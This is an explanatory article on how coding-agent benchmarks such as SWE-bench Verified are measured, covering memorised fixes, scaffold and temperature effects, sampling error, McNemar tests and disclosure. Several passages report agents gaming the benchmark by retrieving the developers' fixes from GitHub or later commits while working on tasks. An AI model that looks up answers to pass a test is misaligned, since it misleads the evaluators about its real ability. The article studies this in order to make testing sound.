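OpenAI first noticed its own models using prior knowledge of fixes when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

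OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out information about the task. After each turn, another model judged how much new information the answer contained. When the signs of contamination were strong, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

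For the username bug, django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash got the gold patch's line numbers right. Its version of the bug report was less accurate, because it included the developers' final pattern instead of the one Grosse had proposed, which began with `\A`.

GPT-5.2 got a fragment of the description of django-11451, in which Django queries its database even when there is no username. It produced the two lines that the developers had added:

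```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. Django sometimes receives the username under another name, such as an email field, and has a step that looks it up there. GPT-5.2 put the new check before that step instead of after it, where the developers had put it, so its version would reject some valid logins. An agent that remembered the fix this way would still have to read the code or test its patch.

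Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in astropy-13236 and quoted the code that the developers removed, along with the comment above it. This is weaker evidence that it remembered the fix, because those lines were in Astropy before the fix and an agent could read them in the container. The prompt also told it what behaviour the developers wanted to stop.

OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated this share by having people reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and check its answers for details it had not yet been shown. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks in Verified, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The first figure includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with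 Django might guess, so the second is better evidence of memorised fixes.

Isolating the container does not prevent an agent from using a fix that its model memorized in training. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and its output arrives through the one connection that has to stay open. The patch also rarely shows whether a fix was memorized. An agent that writes the correct username pattern may have recalled it, worked it out or adapted it from Grosse's report.

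### How much familiarity helps

To estimate how much familiarity raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects without changing what the software does. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote some of the code near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program changed the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the usual tests could still grade the result.

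| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score dropped the most, but its results cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so they are not comparable with the others. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2.0.

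These drops measure more than memorised fixes. An experienced Django developer would also work more slowly if somebody renamed `QuerySet`, and most people would count knowledge of a popular library as a skill. The two models whose steps Chen and colleagues analysed in detail spent more than 80% of their extra steps navigating the code, so some of the drop may come from no longer knowing where things are.

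Strange names could also make any task harder, so Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This test is not very sensitive, because the same proportional drop as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of steps is more informative, as the disguise increased it by 8% on the newer tasks and by 76% on Verified. Most of the extra steps on Verified therefore probably came from losing familiar names.

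### Newer and private tasks

Benchmark makers can avoid memorized fixes by using bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data cutoff, as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench try to do. This protection is temporary because the next model may train on those tasks. Testers also have to know each model's cutoff date, and if they use different tasks for different models, the scores are harder to compare. Even if a model's training data doesn't include the new bug, it can include other material from the same project.

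Using newer tasks does not prevent agents from looking up fixes, because a fix on GitHub is public as soon as the developers merge it. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch from memory. Yet Opus 4.8 retrieved many of SWE-Bench Pro's fixes while working on the tasks.

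Private code can prevent both, because neither the code nor the fix is on the public internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark based on code licensed from companies. The leading agent, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and the 640 runs across eight agents average eight attempts per task for each agent. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck within a task but do not make ten tasks representative of software work in general. If an agent either always or never solved each task, a score near 39% would have a standard error of about 15 points.

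Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published the tasks. When a tester runs a model on its provider's servers, the provider receives the private code that the agent reads, so keeping the tasks out of future training depends on the provider.

FrontierCode 2.0's tasks are unpublished, but they come from open-source projects, so an agent can still find the original change online. Artificial Analysis therefore has to check the logs.

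## Comparing repair rates from different reports

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 solved 57.7% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the Center for AI Safety ran both models in the same scaffold, the ranking reversed, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving 56.7% and GPT-5.4 solving 50.5%.

Each company chose its own scaffold and settings, so the difference between their scores reflects those choices as well as the models, even if neither company made a mistake. A reader can attribute the difference to the models only if everything else matches or someone has shown that the mismatches don't matter.

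### What has to match

Task lists are the easiest thing to check. Leaving out the 16 Verified tasks that Epoch AI omits could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but the usual effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard would have changed only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The version matters more for SWE-Bench Pro, because the October 2026 revision cut the public set from 731 tasks to 642 and reworded many of the rest.

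Both testers should also have used the same images, because two builds from an unpinned recipe can contain different libraries. Results under the same model name may not be comparable either, because several companies may host the same open model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found the widest swings in scores when it changed the host.

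The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly affect the repair rate. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2% for Mistral's coding model Devstral-2. An agent that writes five patches and submits the one it ranks highest will usually score between the two.

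The limits on agents also differ between reports. Epoch AI makes a model submit its current work once it has used 2 million uncached tokens or 20 million cached ones. The Center for AI Safety allows 100 minutes per task, twice as long as Dan and colleagues did. Changing only the memory limits changed the success rate on Terminal-Bench by 6 points.

Reports differ in how they count crashed runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds, excluding attempts lost to infrastructure faults but keeping those that hit a time or token limit. In one run on 45 tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B lost two attempts to infrastructure faults and passed 19 of the other 43, or 44.2%. Counting the two lost attempts as failures would give 42.2%.

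### Sampling error

Suppose that everything matches. Each score still comes from a limited number of tasks, and another set of similar bugs would have given a somewhat different result. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

```
margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of 3.5 percentage points either way. The best agent first scored 12.67% on AgentIssue-Bench's 50 tasks, which gives a margin of about 9 points. The formula is crude for such a low rate on so few tasks, and the Wilson interval, a better approximation, runs from about 6% to 25%. The true margin is probably a little narrower because each agent tried every task three times.

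Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The margin covers only chance differences in which tasks ended up in the benchmark, so it doesn't include errors from faulty tests or from bug reports the benchmark's makers dropped.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A solves 80% of the 500 tasks in Verified and agent B solves 77%. Their 95% confidence intervals, about 76.5–83.5% and 73.3–80.7%, overlap a lot. If the scores are treated as independent, the p-value is about 0.25, so two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

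But the scores aren't independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Suppose their results break down like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 15 | 85 |

McNemar's test uses only the 45 tasks on which the agents' results differed, because the other 455 don't help show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the 45 would be equally likely to be solved by A or by B. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then occur only about 3% of the time (p = 0.025 with the usual approximation, 0.036 with the exact calculation). Comparing results task by task is more sensitive because it removes variation in task difficulty.

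The same three-point lead would be much weaker evidence if A had solved 75 tasks that B missed and B had solved 60 that A missed, since p would be about 0.2. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader can't run the test without the result for each task.

A low p-value from a paired test on one run of each system describes only those two runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a test can't establish that the systems themselves differ. Liu and Han found an example when they compared the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks. In the first set of runs, the two scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Over both sets, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

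### Variation between repeated runs

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one.) The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

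Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results stable. Model servers process many requests in parallel, and tiny rounding differences can change which word is most likely, so the agent continues from different text. In two runs of django-9296 at temperature zero, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run went on to search a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

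Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between two agents whose scores have a standard deviation *s*, each agent needs about 16 × *s*² / *d*² runs. If *s* is 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect one point. Few testers can afford this for an expensive model. Snorkel AI's benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, moved to three runs per model in July 2026 to reduce the variance (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). With the same standard deviation, three runs each would still leave a margin of error of about 2.4 points on the difference between two agents.

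The three models in this experiment were already well behind the best models when it was published. Current models may be steadier, but some vary more than others, so a tester can't safely assume that one model's variation applies to another. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest Verified tasks in three runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got a different result on 6% to 8% of the 445 easier tasks when rerun, but its score moved by less than two points because the gains and losses mostly cancelled. On a web development benchmark, *EvoWeb* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.004 in the overall grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

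On a single task, scores can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Because this was a single machine-learning task with a continuous score, these percentages don't carry over to a benchmark of 500 bugs. They are more relevant to a company that tries two agents on one of its own problems.

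Repeating runs does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Devstral-2's repair rate of 63.5% has a margin of error of about 4.2 points for a single run, and unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks would only reduce that to about 3.6. More runs help most when two agents attempt the same tasks, because the effect of task difficulty then largely cancels out.

Repeated runs can also mislead if the tester publishes only the best one. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten averages 2.3 points above the agent's true score.

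### Tasks from the same few projects

The margins above are calculated as if tasks were independent, but many tasks share a codebase. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 tasks from Django, 386 from SymPy and 229 from scikit-learn among the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench. An agent that understands Django's structure has an advantage on hundreds of tasks.

Even a weak correlation between results on tasks from the same project matters with groups this large. If an agent's results on any two such tasks had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of its score across all 12 projects would be about 5.5 times as large as the simple formula implies. The margin of error for a score of 80% would grow from 1.6 to 3.8 points, and the 2,294 tasks would give about as much precision as 420 unrelated ones. The 0.01 is illustrative, and the real correlation could be higher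 or lower.

Readers need this correction only if they want to know how the agent would do on projects other than these 12.

### The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

SWE-bench publishes each leaderboard entry's result on every task, so outsiders can compare entries in pairs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compares the 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard as of 30 July in this way.

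The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164 of the 500 tasks. The top two solved 396 tasks each and differed on only 36, with each solving 18 that the other failed.

Liu and colleagues then applied McNemar's test to each neighbouring pair among the top 30 entries. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.545), and neither did any entries up to five places apart. The test can detect differences that are large enough. On the original 2,294 tasks, where the 24 entries ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

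To summarise what the ranking supports, Liu and colleagues sorted the top 30 entries into tiers. They went down the list from the best entry and started a new tier whenever an entry was significantly worse than the top entry in the current tier. This gave three tiers, with 8 entries at 76.4–79.2%, 12 at 72.4–75.6% and 10 at 70.4–71.8%. After they corrected for the large number of comparisons, only two tiers remained, with 19 and 11 entries. Entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, since there may have been too little data to detect a difference.

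Adding similar tasks could help separate the leading agents, but at the current rate of disagreement, a typical pair of neighbours near the top would need about 26,000 tasks. Removing the tasks that all the leaders solve or fail wouldn't help, because McNemar's test is already based only on tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. It would only spread out the scores and make small differences look more important.

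The same study compared entries that used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds, and its results ranged from 168 to 317 solved tasks, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. The top 30 entries span only 8.8 points. The best scaffold also depended on the model, and two of the comparisons reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

I doubt that the scaffolds alone caused the whole 29.8-point difference. Different teams made these entries at different times, with different amounts of effort. Three entries used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same scaffold, from the software company EPAM, yet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the study's cleaned-up model names may combine them. Only 46% of the Verified entries had a usable label for a single model.

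The analysis also uses a single run per entry, so its tests leave out run-to-run variation. The entries end in 2025, so the tiers don't describe 2026 models or the gaps between them. Liu and colleagues accept the benchmark's verdicts, although some of its tasks are broken. They argue that the shared failures are mostly hard tasks, citing Verified reviewers' estimates that 33% of them would take over an hour. But Aggarwal and Hu flagged unfair tests in 85% of the tasks that none of their 30 submissions solved, so faults in the benchmark probably caused many of the 51 shared failures.

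### How much the scaffold matters when the model is fixed

Scaffolds differ in almost every part of their design. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 scaffolds. The number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37, and there were seven methods of shortening overlong conversations across the 13. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

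Those results don't show how much of the difference would have appeared between two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same one. They ran Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the same tasks, with no internet access and at most 300 steps per attempt. Time limits differed between the scaffolds for some models, but giving OpenCode the same limit as Claude Code barely changed its result with Qwen3.8-27B. At the median, a rerun changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest Verified tasks, changing the scaffold also changed it on 13%, and changing the model changed it on 26%.

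No scaffold was best overall. On the 445 other tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than five points. Larger differences depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hardest tasks it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Qwen3.8-27B probably scored low with OpenCode because of how OpenCode handles long responses. Both OpenCode and Claude Code limit the length of a single response, but when the model exceeded the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

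Liu and Han's smaller effects are consistent with the large ranges on the leaderboard, because they tested three polished products with models trained to use tools, whereas many of the leaderboard's scaffolds were early experiments. I expect switching between well-made scaffolds today to change the repair rate by a few percentage points, with occasional exceptions for particular models. Costs can differ far more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and had no detectable advantage in repair rate.

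### Running every model under the same conditions

SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard tests all models on Verified with the same configuration of mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line. SWE-bench marks changes to the setup with version numbers. It says it makes general fixes but does not tune the scaffold for higher scores. Bash Only is now the default view of Verified on the benchmark's website. Vals AI, a company that tests models, also used a scaffold with only a command line, because AI companies use different methods to get the results they report.

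Identical settings don't affect all models equally, though. Bash Only sets the temperature to zero where a model allows it. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, a temperature of zero made no real difference to Devstral-2 but lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold.

The Center for AI Safety saw a similar problem with scaffolds. It ran SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, which also offers only a command line, and checked its setup by running OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold:

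| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

All three models did better in Codex, by 4 to 15 points. In Codex, GPT-5.4 came within two points of Claude Opus 4.6's score in Terminus-2, a difference too small to rank them. The uniform runs therefore show that the companies' published lead for GPT-5.4 was unreliable, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 is the better model. Testing models in a common scaffold measures how well they work with one simple set of tools. A customer who will use Codex or Claude Code needs a test of the model in that scaffold.

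Before the Center could trust its own runs, it had to repair Harbor, the software that started the containers and graded the patches. Agents could access GitHub and later commits through Harbor. The Center's version blocks GitHub, moves the original history to an obscure folder, gives the agent a new history with a single commit, and restores the original for grading. The original history is still in the container, so an agent might find it by searching, and the Center acknowledges that its fixes may be incomplete. It published them along with the resources for each task, 8 processors and 16 GB of memory.

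### What benchmark papers disclose

Many reports leave out details like these. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) write in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that they became interested in the problem when two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what appeared to be the same model. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which score to cite.

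They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest or the cost of running the models.

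The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. This is somewhat harsh, because it got zero for not describing an agent scaffold when it had tested models without one. It would have scored 0.25 with that category left out. One person did all the scoring. The audit is good evidence that important details are often missing, but it covered papers that introduced benchmarks, not company announcements of scores, so it doesn't show how often companies omit them.

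To make disclosure easier, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the testing software automatically save a structured file with each result. The file would record the task list, scaffold version, image digest, model settings, date, cost and how many failures of each kind occurred.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how the testers limited leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also report a separate score for them.

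Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them. A company can't publish private tasks without exposing them to future training, but it could let an outside auditor inspect them. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI didn't identify which tasks it had found broken in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. With a list of those tasks and each agent's result on every task, anyone could calculate the agents' scores on the remaining tasks.

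The two proposals complement each other, because documenting runs and auditing benchmarks address different problems.

### What a report has to publish

Nobody can repeat a run exactly once a company has withdrawn the model. Others can still repeat the grading and make a fair comparison if the report includes:

- The identifier of every task and the benchmark's version. Epoch AI's choice of 484 Verified tasks could turn a score of 80.0% into 82.6%.
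- The number of bug reports collected and the reasons for dropping the others. AgentIssue-Bench kept 50 of 201, so an agent that repaired 12.67% of its tasks could have a rate anywhere from 3% to 78% over all the reports.
- The digest of each image, a public copy, and the results of running the gold patch in it. Of the Docker builds that Malka and colleagues repeated, 28% no longer produced an image.
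- The operating system and processor. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54.9% of the Linux tasks in *OS-Bench* when only the Linux tests counted, and 24.2% when its patches also had to pass on Windows.
- Memory and time limits, with the number of crashed and late runs and how they counted. Scoring late runs as failures would have cut Gemini 3.8 Flash from 94.9% to about 85% on the revised SWE-Bench Pro.
- The scaffold's version, prompts and tools. GPT-5.4 mini scored 12 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2.
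- The exact model, its host, its settings and the date of the run. A temperature of zero cost DeepSWE-preview 11 points.
- The agent's network access and whether the container held later commits. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' fix in 312 of 439 attempts.
- The number of attempts per task, how the agent or tester chose among them, and the score of every run. Five attempts raised Devstral-2's success rate from 63.5% to 76.2%.
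- All test scripts and mocks, with a record of changes to them and to the rules for judging patches. AgentIssue-Bench's best rate of correct repairs fell from 12.67% to 4.67% between versions of the paper.
- The patch and verdict for every task. Yu and colleagues used stored patches to regrade the leading agent on Verified with stronger tests, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.
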